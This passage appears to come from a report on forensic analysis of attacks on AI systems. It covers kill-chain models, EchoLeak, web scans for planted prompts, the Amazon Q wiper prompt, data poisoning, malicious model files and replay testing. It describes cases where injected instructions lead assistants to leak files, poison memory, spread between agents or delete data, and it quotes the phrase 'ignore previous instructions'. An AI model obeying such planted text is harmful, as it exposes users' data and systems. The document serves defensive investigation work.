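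ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. The two share many tactic headings, but the contents differ. As Krawczyk and colleagues describe it, persistence in ATLAS often means a back door in the model. Privilege escalation can mean a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. ATLAS also covers actions with no close equivalent in an ordinary break-in, such as building a copy of a model to practise an attack on.

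Krawczyk and colleagues call these headings "phases", which is a little misleading because a tactic describes an attacker's purpose, not when something happened. If an incident has entries under five tactics, the events they describe could have happened in almost any order. An entry also doesn't always describe a criminal's behaviour, since ATLAS's case studies include exercises as well as incidents.

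Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose a kill chain for prompt-based attacks. They use "promptware" for prompts that act like malware by misusing the permissions and tools of the application that reads them. Its seven stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective.

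Most of these names come from older models, but their order and contents are different. Reconnaissance happens after the attacker has got in, when the prompt makes the model list the files and tools it can reach. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking. Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet. Brodt and colleagues found only two cases of command and control that worked through prompts alone. In one, from October 2024, researchers planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep checking a GitHub page for new commands.

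The proposal by Brodt and colleagues lets analysts record what happens after an injection. Many reports use only the label "prompt injection", which covers both a chatbot that tells a rude joke and an assistant that sends out a company's files. Brodt and colleagues also explain which stages depend on others, so an analyst who finds command and control knows to look for persistence.

Their figures are less useful. They analysed 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 and report that attacks have come to involve more stages. But they put researchers' demonstrations and real incidents in the same table, so the trend partly reflects what researchers have been trying to show. Only three of the cases are from 2023. The number of attacks with four or more stages is also inconsistent: it is "at least twenty-one" in the abstract, "at least fifteen" in the introduction, and 22 in the table.

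An attack with more stages isn't necessarily worse. In one three-stage demonstration, a website took over Devin, an AI system that writes software, and ran malicious code on its machine. A four-stage attack on Slack AI, an assistant for a workplace messaging service, leaked private messages.

### Why a missing stage is something to look for

Philosophers' idea of a mechanism helps to explain what a chain of stages can and can't establish. A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce a result. In a heart, for example, the chambers contract and the valves open and close in an order that pumps blood. Jonathan Spring and Eric Hatleback argue that a kill chain is also a mechanism. Its parts include emails, flaws and servers, its activities include sending and installing, and together they produce a theft.

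*Security intrusions as mechanisms*, a post on the Bentham's Gaze blog that introduces Spring and Hatleback's paper, gives the example of a drive-by download, in which a web page puts malicious software on a visitor's machine. This is one of several ways to carry out the delivery stage, and is itself a smaller mechanism with its own parts. An investigator starts with a general outline of how drive-by downloads work, uses it to decide which network addresses to look for, and fills in the particular web address and script. Spring and Hatleback think good investigators already work this way, but that nobody has described the method well enough to teach it to beginners. In later work, Spring examines botnets, network attacks and malware analysis to see how people can build general knowledge in a field that changes so much.

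If an investigator has filled in all but one stage of the outline, they can form a hypothesis about the missing stage and test it. Caltagirone and colleagues give an invented example. An attacker takes over a network administrator's computer at Gadgets Inc. and uses it to search the web for "most important research ever", which leads to a second company. That company's chief research officer then gets a malicious email from the administrator's account. The analysts have no evidence of how the attacker learned the officer's address and job. They suppose that the attacker looked through the administrator's contacts, draw that step with a dashed line, and check the computer's logs. If the logs rule it out, they need another explanation, such as a staff page on the second company's website.

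The dashed line matters because Caltagirone and colleagues think most analysts fail to write down their hypotheses, and that confusing hypotheses with facts is even more dangerous. In their model, an analyst marks each link between two events as actual or hypothesised and gives it a confidence level.

People often fill gaps in the evidence by analogy with earlier cases. Suppose the retailer discovers that its chatbot issued a £50 voucher for an order that didn't qualify, but has already deleted the receipt the customer uploaded. In three earlier cases, the receipt contained a hidden instruction. That is a good reason to search the backups for the missing receipt, but it doesn't show what this customer uploaded. The customer may have argued with the chatbot until it issued the voucher.

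If the analyst writes "hidden instruction" in the gap anyway, the retailer's records will contain four such cases. The next analyst will find the pattern more convincing, although nobody has found new evidence.

Reasoning backwards from a late stage of an attack can cause the same mistake. Hutchins and colleagues could assume that earlier stages had succeeded because a back door can't run unless they have. In Brodt and colleagues' model, attackers can skip stages, combine them or carry them out at the same time. If an assistant leaks a file because of an injected instruction, the instruction must have reached the model, but there may have been no jailbreak, because the model might have sent the file without one.

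### A test for borrowed concepts

Before applying a concept from ordinary security to an AI system, an analyst should ask which feature of ordinary intrusions made the concept work there, and whether the new case shares that feature. The answer can differ between two attacks on the same model.

A file hash is useful because many victims receive the same file, as happens with malicious model files. Everyone who downloads a particular file from Hugging Face gets the same bytes, so a company can search its machines for the hashes that Krawczyk and colleagues list and be almost certain of any match. Prompts mostly lack this uniformity because an attacker can word them differently for each victim.

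Krawczyk and colleagues suggest several ways to measure similarity when an attacker has altered a file. Fuzzy hashing gives similar results for files that share long stretches of content, and tools such as TLSH produce short summaries that a computer can compare quickly. Bianco places fuzzy hashes near the top of his pyramid, alongside tools, because they are harder to evade than exact hashes. In deep hashing, a program extracts features of a model, such as its weights or network structure, and turns them into a string of ones and zeros. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ, so 10110010 and 10110110 have a distance of one. A small distance suggests that the models are related.

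Similarity scores may help analysts find altered copies of a known malicious model, but similarity alone isn't suspicious. Developers often make new models by adjusting an existing one, so thousands of harmless models closely resemble each other. In a Pickle file, the malicious part may be a few lines of code beside several gigabytes of ordinary weights. The whole file would then score as very similar to the clean original. Comparing the code separately from the weights would avoid this.

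Similarity scores for prompts have to depend on meaning, because two instructions with the same purpose may share hardly any words. Krawczyk and colleagues mention methods that try to preserve meaning, but leave the design and testing of indicators for AI to future research. For now, suspicious weights and odd patterns in datasets are only proposed indicators, so analysts should not treat a match on one like a matching hash.

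**Persistence.** In an ordinary intrusion, persistence means that the intruder has left something on the machine that keeps working after a restart, so they don't have to break in again. An instruction in a chatbot's long-term memory persists in a similar way. ChatGPT would add it to every later conversation, whatever the user asked about. Brodt and colleagues also count an instruction in an email or document that an assistant might retrieve later. This form is weaker because the instruction does nothing until somebody asks a question that makes the assistant retrieve it. An attacker can't use either form against a model with no memory and no stored documents.

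Counting the weaker form of persistence has a large effect on the results. A malicious email waiting unread in an inbox is only at the delivery stage in Lockheed Martin's chain, but can count as both initial access and persistence in the promptware chain. Nine of the 36 cases have this kind of persistence. Without it, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17.

**Vulnerability and patch.** Programmers can often trace an ordinary software flaw to an exact line of code, and correcting that line stops the attack on every machine that receives the patch. In SQL injection, for example, attackers type database commands into a website form, and programmers can block the attack by sending the site's own commands and the user's text to the database separately. Brodt and colleagues and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both reject the comparison between SQL injection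 and prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and other text together and can't reliably tell them apart.

A company can still close one route, for instance by stopping its assistant from loading images from unknown websites. In a report about a prompt injection, "patched" may therefore mean only that one version of the attack no longer works. Readers should check what the company changed before concluding that it has solved the problem.

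An exploit is valuable to attackers because it works repeatedly and on other people's machines. Prompts vary in how well they do this. In 2023, researchers found strings of characters that made several different models ignore their restrictions, so one attack could work in many places. But an analyst who calls a prompt an exploit should give its success rate, or readers will assume it is as reliable as ordinary attack code.

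**Lateral movement.** An intruder moves laterally by using control of one machine to gain control of another. The term fits an attack on AI systems if a second system comes under the attacker's control. Morris II, a self-copying prompt that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, spread in a very similar way. It made an email assistant include a copy of the prompt in outgoing messages, and the assistants that received them started following it too.

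Some of Brodt and colleagues' other examples don't qualify as lateral movement. In one, a calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate the user's home devices and start a video call. The effects were serious, but the assistant was using permissions it already had. Brodt and colleagues classify four of their 11 cases of lateral movement as this type. An analyst would do better to describe them as misuse of the assistant's permissions, since a company would respond by restricting those permissions, not by searching for other infected systems.

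### EchoLeak stage by stage

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and Copilot could then leak private data without the employee clicking on anything.

Brodt and colleagues record four stages, and the table below adds how well supported each one is. "Observed" would mean that someone found the stage in the records of a real attack, "demonstrated" would mean that researchers made it happen, and "inferred" would mean that it depends on an analyst's interpretation.

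| Stage | What happened in EchoLeak | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Copilot read an email from outside the company | Demonstrated by researchers |
| Privilege escalation | Copilot automatically combined the email with the company's own material | Inferred |
| Reconnaissance | No entry | Not claimed |
| Persistence | The email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it | Inferred |
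| Command and control | No entry | Not claimed |
| Lateral movement | No entry | Not claimed |
| Actions on objective | Private data left the company without a click | Demonstrated by researchers |

No stage is marked as observed because the entry describes a flaw and what it allowed, with no real attacker involved. EchoLeak is "demonstrated" on the five-level scale of claims.

Privilege escalation is marked as inferred because Brodt and colleagues define it as getting past a restriction that would otherwise have stopped the model. Copilot is meant to combine emails with documents, and the entry doesn't show that the model refused anything or had to be persuaded. An analyst could reasonably leave the stage blank and describe the combination as part of how the attacker got in.

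The case for persistence is also weak. The email stayed in the mailbox, which fits the definition, but this doesn't show that the instructions worked twice or survived an attempt to remove them. Someone who reads only that EchoLeak "achieved persistence" might picture an attacker who kept access to the company for weeks.

The table is still useful to a company that suspects a real attack of this kind. The company can search its email archive for the message, check whether Copilot retrieved the message along with private files, and look for an unexplained request to an outside server. Each search could show that a stage in the table happened, or give the company a reason to remove that stage.

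### The case for borrowing, and the main criticism

The borrowed models give people who work on different systems a common vocabulary. Security teams already know what persistence and exfiltration mean, and Krawczyk and colleagues point out that companies can add ATLAS directly to their existing threat intelligence feeds. Tools that search for file hashes can search for malicious model files without changes.

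Many incidents also include conventional attack methods. In two of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, researchers used a prompt injection to make an AI agent run code that installed a conventional back door. From then on, the old kill chain applied in full, as did every tool for finding back doors. A team using a completely new framework for AI would have to describe part of such an attack in one set of terms and the rest in another.

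Models borrowed from intrusion analysis can also speed up detection. Lockheed Martin stopped an attack that used an unknown flaw because its analysts had recorded every stage of two earlier attempts. The same approach would help against an attacker who rewords a prompt for every victim but always sends the stolen data to the same server.

The main criticism is that people who expect stages will find them. *Cybersecurity in practice* (Muller, 2024) examines how the kill chain shapes what security staff do and how they come to see something as a threat. In the Danish decoy study, for example, most requests were only for the software version or details of the models. An analyst working from a kill chain would call these requests reconnaissance. That implies the visitors were preparing for something worse, although some may have been researchers making a count.

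Prompt-based attacks make the problem worse because several stages can happen in one step. A single email can contain the instruction, the jailbreak and the request for data, and if the AI model processes them all at once, the log has only one entry. An analyst who then reports that the attacker "gained access, escalated privileges and then stole data" has taken that order from the intrusion model, not from the log.

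Brodt and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism, offering their chain as a tool for structured thinking and saying that its boundaries aren't always sharp. Caltagirone and colleagues note that nobody has found a set of phases that fits all malicious activity. Defenders of stage models can add that analysts without a model make assumptions too, and that an empty row in a table at least shows others where to look.

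This is a good answer as long as the analyst leaves the empty rows empty and keeps the inferred ones labeled. For a single incident, this takes one extra column, as in the table for EchoLeak. The labels tend to get lost when someone adds up the stages. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak among 22 attacks with four or more stages, although researchers clearly demonstrated only two of its four.

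## Confirming that an attack happened and that it worked

A hidden instruction in a document shows only that somebody wrote it. To show that the instruction worked, an analyst needs records of what the model received and did at the time. Many of those records disappear unless someone saves them quickly.

### Records to preserve

After a suspected attack on a language model, an analyst should ask for eight kinds of record.

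| Record | What it can prove | What an analyst loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | What the attacker wrote, and whether it reached the model | The means to repeat the test or work out which words mattered |
| Model version | Which model made the decision | A fair replay, since the company may have changed the model |
| System instructions (the operator's standing orders to the model) | What the model had orders to do or refuse | The difference between a model that broke a rule and one that followed a bad rule |
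| Retrieved documents | Which outside text the model read before it answered | The route by which a hidden instruction got in |
| Sampling settings | How much chance affected the choice of words | A reliable estimate of how often the attack works |
| Outputs | What the model told the user | Evidence that the model followed the instruction in its reply |
| Tool calls | What the model did, when and with what details | The difference between an action and a claim to have acted |
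| Later effects | Money, data or service that somebody lost | Any evidence of harm |

The exact input is the text that reached the model, which can differ from the original file. Software often strips a web page down to plain text before a model reads it, which can delete a hidden instruction or make it look like part of the article. An analyst needs both the page as the server sent it and the text the model received.

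A single saved exchange may not be enough to confirm an attack. MITRE describes an ATLAS exercise in which a researcher emailed a hidden instruction for Google's model Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then search the user's files for a document about cats and print it. An investigator who saved only that next request and its reply would see Gemini open a private document for no apparent reason. In another exercise, a shared Google document planted false facts in ChatGPT's memory, where they affected every later conversation. In that case, an investigator needs a copy of the memory and, if possible, the conversation that created each entry.

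Attackers can also alter the records. ATLAS includes a case in which an attacker steals a user's login token from a chatbot's desktop program. The token lets them send prompts as the user and then edit or delete messages in the history. Many of these programs load the history only once, so the extra prompts may never appear on the user's screen. The provider's log is therefore better evidence than a screenshot.

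Web pages also change. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) collected thousands of prompt injections from public websites. When they revisited the pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements were gone. Anyone who had saved only the addresses would have lost about a third of those injections.

### Evidence for four kinds of attack

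The same five levels of claim apply to every kind of attack, but the evidence for each level differs.

| Kind of attack | Attempt | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Somebody planted instructions where a model was likely to read them | The model read and followed them, with the effect the attacker wanted | Somebody lost money, data or service because of that effect |
| Data poisoning | Somebody deliberately supplied bad data or documents | The data entered training or retrieval and changed the model's behaviour, compared with a clean version | The changed behaviour caused a loss |
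| Evasion | Somebody deliberately altered an input | The alteration changed the model's decision | The wrong decision let a fraud, a virus or an accident through |
| Malicious model file | Somebody put hidden code in a file and offered it to others | The code ran when a victim loaded the file | The code stole, deleted or damaged something |

Krawczyk and colleagues describe a checklist for harm from the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, a scheme for classifying AI incidents. It requires all four of these elements: someone who suffered the harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

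The OECD's incident monitor applies a looser standard. Its entry *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN hid prompts in code repositories and got Anthropic's coding assistant to run malicious commands. The entry calls this "direct harm to developers through potential unauthorized access", but potential access isn't direct harm, and researchers demonstrating a flaw are not victims of it. *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026) has the same problem. It describes a flaw that let attackers steal passwords for cloud services and counts the harm as "realized", but its summary doesn't identify anyone whose password was stolen. The monitor marks these summaries as AI-generated, so a reader should look for the original report before counting either incident.

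### Prompt injection

An analyst has to show that somebody planted the text, that the model read it, that the model followed it, and that following it had an effect. Analysts often provide good evidence that the text was planted but assume the other three points.

A malicious file on a victim's computer may never have reached the model. AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers injections that researchers had demonstrated in two of its coding tools. The attacks required an open chat session and an intentional command to access the malicious file. To confirm a real case, an investigator would check the session's log for that command and see whether it came before the suspicious action.

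The evidence that a model followed a malicious instruction has to be a change in its behavior. A warning in the reply doesn't prove that the attack failed. Khodayari and colleagues recorded six tests in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

What counts as the effect depends on what the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted a flattering product summary, the reply is the effect, but for a £50 voucher from a retailer's chatbot, the analyst needs the record of the voucher.

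### What scans of the public web have found

Khodayari and colleagues carried out the largest count with published figures. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They also searched Shodan and Censys, a similar service. The three sources produced 31,206 matches, and 15,387 passed the team's checks. The rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

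The team confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl alone, about one in every 124,000 addresses searched. That is a minimum, because the search could find only known phrases in text. It would miss instructions in images, and probably those in other languages.

This study counts an injection as "confirmed" if the text works as an instruction to an automated system, even without evidence that a model read it. Two reviewers checked matches in the pages by grouping similar ones and inspecting examples. The team accepted every match in an HTTP header, a line of technical information that a server sends before the page, because an ordinary header is unlikely to contain such a phrase. This rule is sensible, but the team used it to confirm 7,887 of the 15,387 cases, just over half.

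Many of the injections are copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the total. The most common template, which tells the model to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Four of the ten most common templates each appear on only one website.

Few of these texts were meant to steal anything. The team found 13 texts, on ten websites, that contained requests for secrets or hidden instructions, and 157 that contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. A website owner who writes "do not train on this content" has planted an instruction, but few people would call it an attack.

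The study did not show that any of the 15,387 injections had affected a system in real use. It instead tested a sample in the laboratory. The team chose 100 different prompts and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
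|---|---|---|
| Plain text taken from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The low figure for full responses is partly misleading. About a quarter of those runs produced no answer because the page was too long for the model, so they aren't evidence that the model resisted the injection. Small models were the easiest to influence, following the injection in 8% of runs with plain text.

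The plain-text figure may be too low for a different reason. Stripping a page normally removes its headers and comments, where many of the injections were, so some runs may have counted instructions the model never received as instructions it read and ignored. The 1.6% also can't be multiplied by 15,387 to estimate real successes, because the team sampled distinct prompts rather than typical pages, and nobody knows how many AI systems visited those pages or what they were trying to do there.

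The study also looked at how long injections last. For most of the affected Common Crawl pages, the Internet Archive had a copy from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. But this method makes injections look longer-lived than they are, because it leaves out any that were removed before October 2025.

Google's search of Common Crawl, which earlier sections mentioned for its false alarms, provides even less evidence about whether attacks worked. Google looked for familiar phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Google showed one deletion attempt, which it thought was unlikely to work. It reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February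 2026 but gives no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

AI News (2026) reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, and attributed the finding to Google. Google had found instructions to AI agents on web pages, but did not report that any agent had followed them.

### The Amazon Q extension

The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 shows how far an attack can get without any evidence of harm. Amazon Q is an AI assistant for programmers, and one version is an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains how an intruder obtained an access token, a kind of password for software, that gave them permission to change the extension's public code on GitHub.

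Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces what happened next from public records. On 13 July, an account called atonaamz added a file in which Zenity found nothing wrong. Less than an hour later, someone using the name lkmanka58 added a prompt to that file telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Twenty minutes after that, lkmanka58 changed the script that packages the extension so that it would replace a genuine file with this one. The script did this only in the version meant for the public, so tests on other versions wouldn't have found it. Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

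This is strong evidence that the intruder broke into Amazon's release process and got malicious instructions onto users' machines. The next step appears to have failed. The planted code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line program, allow it to use every tool without asking, and give it those instructions. AWS examined the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from working.

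AWS says that the code failed to execute. Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* reports that the code did start when the user opened the extension, but that the error kept it from calling the command-line program. In both accounts, somebody planted the prompt, but it never reached a model.

AWS had an interest in finding no harm. Still, examining the code can support a broader conclusion than searching customers' logs, because an error in the file would stop it on every machine. AWS also published the hash of version 1.84.0, so anyone who kept a copy can check that it is the right one and run it on an isolated computer.

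JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes how the planted code would have called the command-line program, but it cites Amazon for the claim that no users were affected. AWS and JFrog therefore count as a single source for the absence of victims.

Users could have looked for a file called CLEANER.LOG, where the prompt told the agent to record its deletions. Finding it would have been evidence that the agent had run, but its absence would have been weaker evidence that the agent hadn't, since an agent might delete files without recording them.

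Published descriptions of the outcome vary. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story, said the risk of the code wiping computers appeared low. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, although AWS describes a mistake in the attacker's code. One step in the ATLAS record states that the prompt caused the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Anyone who copied the steps into a spreadsheet would record destruction that AWS says did not happen.

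PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS, lists the incident as an example of data destruction, a technique labeled "realized." The label doesn't require the attack to have succeeded, but readers could easily take it to mean that someone lost data.

The number of people at risk is also uncertain. According to the OECD entry, the release exposed nearly a million users. That figure probably comes from the extension's total installations, which SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) puts at more than 964,000. The total covers every version since the extension first appeared. The number of people who installed version 1.84.0 would be smaller and would depend on how long it was available.

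The sources also disagree about when Amazon replaced the malicious version. Zenity Labs dates the clean version, 1.85.0, to the early hours of 19 July, about 31 hours after the malicious one. Fortune (2025) says the malicious version was public for two days. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), a copy of an article by the news site BleepingComputer, says that Amazon started investigating on 23 July and released the clean version the next day. The GitHub records have exact times, so they are better evidence for when Amazon changed the code, but they don't show when users' computers received the update.

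Investigators had to work quickly because public traces were disappearing. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's activity from GitHub. Removing malicious code is a normal part of cleanup, but it also removes evidence. mbgsec (2025), the blog where Zenity's timeline first appeared, explains how to recover some of it. GH Archive, an independent record of GitHub activity, had saved the identifiers of the changes, and GitHub still displays a change to anyone who has its identifier.

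Zenity couldn't establish by this method whether atonaamz was an innocent bystander. It also couldn't confirm the intruder's claim to 404 Media that they had received administrator access after proposing a change to the code, which Zenity's timeline places in late June. Zenity searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month and found none. The intruder may have used another account, or the story may be false.

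That doubt affects how much weight to give the intruder's other claims. Fortune reports that the intruder wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and did not intend to carry out an attack. If so, the syntax error could have been deliberate. The available evidence supports the conclusion that the intruder successfully attacked Amazon's release process and, at most, tried to destroy users' data.

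### Data poisoning

To show that poisoning succeeded, an analyst has to trace the bad data into the model and find out how the model would have behaved without it. Suppose a retailer uses a filter to detect forged receipts and retrains it every month on receipts that employees have marked as genuine. Someone submits 200 genuine receipts with a small blue dot in the corner. The next month, forged receipts with a blue dot start getting through.

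The 200 receipts in the company's inbox are evidence of, at most, an attempt. The training program may have discarded them as duplicates, so the analyst needs a saved copy of that month's training data to check. The analyst then needs to test the filter on forged receipts with and without the dot. If it accepts 90% of those with a dot and 5% of the others, the dot clearly affects whether the filter accepts a forged receipt.

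But the dot might have fooled the filter before anyone poisoned it, in which case the attack is evasion. The analyst therefore has to train the filter again without the 200 receipts, keeping everything else the same. If the retrained filter accepts only 5% of forged receipts with a dot, the poisoned data caused the change. Training is partly random, so repeating it several times with each dataset is safer.

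Retraining a large language model for this purpose could cost millions of pounds, so an investigator may have to compare the model with an earlier version instead. This comparison provides weaker evidence because the developer probably changed many other things between the two versions.

Poisoned documents are much easier to test because the analyst can remove the document and ask the same question again. In the ATLAS exercise on Slack AI, a researcher used a public channel to post a message that looked relevant to anyone searching for a particular API key (a password for a software service). When the victim asked for the key, Slack AI found both the researcher's message and the real key, which was in a private channel. It then followed the message's instructions and produced a false error message with a link whose address contained the key.

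At that point the poisoning had changed Slack AI's answer, but the key would reach the researcher's server only if the victim clicked the link. To confirm a real case, an analyst would want the list of retrieved messages, the answer, and a record of the click. The analyst could also ask the question again with the planted message deleted, to check whether that message had changed the answer.

### Evasion

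Models often make mistakes, so the analyst has to show that somebody altered the input on purpose and that the alteration changed the result. Both are easiest to show when the unaltered input is available. In a case like the Cylance attack mentioned earlier, an analyst can remove the text added to the malware and run both files through the same version of the antivirus product. If the product blocks the shorter file and allows the longer one, the added text changed the result.

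The added text had no function in the malware, which is some evidence that it was added to fool the product. A series of attempts would be stronger evidence. Suppose one account uploads 40 versions of a forged receipt to the retailer's filter, each with slightly different shading, and stops when one gets through. A customer with a bad camera might upload three blurred photographs, but is unlikely to upload 40 with such small and regular changes.

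The comparison also needs a control. If the filter rejects receipts with a score above 0.50 and the original receipt scores 0.51, almost any change, even resaving the image, could move it below the limit. The analyst should make several ordinary changes of about the same size to the original. If the suspicious version scores 0.05 and the ordinary ones all stay near 0.51, the alteration was probably designed to fool the filter.

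When the original input isn't available, the analyst can try to reconstruct it by undoing the alteration. If the attacker put stickers on a road sign, for example, the analyst may have to photograph the sign again without them. Light and distance will have changed, so the result is less certain. To show harm, the analyst then has to link the wrong decision to a payment, an infection or a crash.

### Malicious model files

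An analyst who finds hidden code in a model file should still check whether it runs under normal conditions and whether it has harmed anyone. The two malicious models that ReversingLabs (2025) announced on 6 February show why both checks are needed.

ReversingLabs found malicious machine-learning models on Hugging Face, whose scanner hadn't marked them as unsafe. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, code in the models checked the operating system and then opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address. A reverse shell makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and accept commands from it. This behavior establishes that the models contained malicious code.

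It was less clear whether the code would run. The models were in PyTorch format, which normally uses ZIP compression, but whoever made them had used 7z instead. Kowatek's *Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Exploit Novel Attack Technique* notes that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open such a file. A victim would have had to unpack it first or load it some other way.

The Pickle files inside were also broken, but a program carries out the instructions in a Pickle file in order, so malicious instructions near the beginning can run before it reaches the broken part. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software supply chains, warns that broken files could still run malicious code on a developer's machine. It adds that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and that the scanner's developers improved it to detect threats in broken files.

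ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a working attack. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that the models "have opened a reverse shell on infected systems", which implies victims. ReversingLabs' evidence supports the weaker claim that the files could open a reverse shell. A company could check whether it was a victim by searching its network records for connections to the fixed address. A connection would show that the code had run, and the commands sent over it would show what the attacker did.

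In an earlier case, in early 2024, JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran hidden code, the group Smith and Ingram discussed. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of JFrog's findings, says that about half could hijack objects on a user's device and about 20% opened a reverse shell. It adds that many of the files, including one called goober2, appeared to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network, and may have been the work of security researchers.

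JFrog considered only ten of the models truly malicious. If it had counted every flagged model as an attack, the total would have been about ten times too high. The scanner may still have been right about the other 90, because a file planted by a researcher can contain real attack code. A false alarm in the stricter sense is a file whose code does nothing harmful. JFrog also looked for evidence of intent that the code couldn't provide, by setting up a decoy computer with fake secrets to attract the person behind one of the reverse shells.

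Download counts don't show how many people ran a file, either. In another ATLAS exercise, a researcher published an add-on for AI agents called "What Would Elon Do?" and used a script to inflate its download count. The add-on only contacted the researcher's server and displayed a warning. The ATLAS record nevertheless includes a step for harm, which lists damage the researcher could have caused, such as stolen passwords and malware. The text makes clear that none of this happened, but a program that only counted the steps would record the harm as real.

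### Replay testing

Because language models vary their answers, an attack that once worked can fail when an analyst repeats it. The analyst can calculate how much a run of failures proves, for example if they upload the doctored receipt to the retailer's chatbot 20 times and never get a voucher.

If the true success rate is r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

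r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. If the true rate were higher, 20 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Replays, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty failures therefore don't refute a report that the receipt once worked. The analyst can only say that it usually fails on the current system.

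The row for a single replay applies to the test by Khodayari and colleagues, who ran each prompt once for every combination of model and page format. Together, the 5,200 runs give a fair idea of the average success rate for summaries. But one failed run of a prompt on one model is almost no evidence about whether the same prompt would work there on another day.

The formula also assumes that the replays reproduce the conditions of the original event. Many models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. If the retailer's chatbot used a high temperature and the analyst sets it to zero, the model may give nearly the same refusal 20 times, and those 20 replays would provide little more evidence than one. The analyst should also check that the service isn't returning a saved answer.

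Live web pages make this harder because they change between tests. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sits between an AI agent and the web and inserts injections into real pages as the agent requests them, using 820 attack texts from six published collections. A security team can therefore repeat the same test on the websites its agent normally visits. The results show how vulnerable the agent is to those texts, but they don't show whether an attacker ever used one against it.

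When some replays succeed, the analyst should run the same number without the hidden instruction. Suppose the doctored receipt produces three vouchers in 20 attempts and a clean copy produces none. If the hidden line made no difference, there would still be about a 12% chance that all three vouchers would come from the doctored receipt. If the split were six to none, the chance would be about 1%. The analyst could also run 100 attempts with each receipt to get stronger evidence.

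Even a convincing set of replays shows only that the attack could have worked. If the retailer's voucher log for the day of the incident is complete and contains no voucher, the original attempt failed. If the log is missing, an accurate report would say that a stranger attempted the attack and the analyst later demonstrated that it can work, but that the outcome of the original attempt is unknown.

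## Weighing an attack against other explanations

Suppose the retailer's chatbot normally issues about ten vouchers a day, but one Monday it issues sixty, fifty of them to customers whose orders don't qualify. At least five causes other than an attack could produce the same entries in the voucher log, but an analyst who has just read about prompt injection will probably suspect an attack.

| Explanation | What might have happened | What would point to it |
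|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The chatbot misread order numbers | Similar mistakes in earlier weeks |
| Change in the data | The retailer started selling abroad, and the chatbot can't read the new receipts | Mistakes mostly on foreign orders |
| Faulty update | A new version lost the rule about which orders qualify | Mistakes that began with the update and affected all kinds of customer |
| Curious user | Somebody told the chatbot to pretend they were the manager, to see what it would do | One ordinary account and unspent vouchers |
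| Researcher's test | A contractor uploaded doctored receipts | A contract, test accounts and a report to the retailer |
| Attack | Somebody hid instructions in receipts to get money | Hidden text, new accounts and vouchers spent within hours |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. An update on Sunday night might have removed the rule, and a few customers might have noticed on Monday and told their friends.

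### Comparing how well each explanation fits

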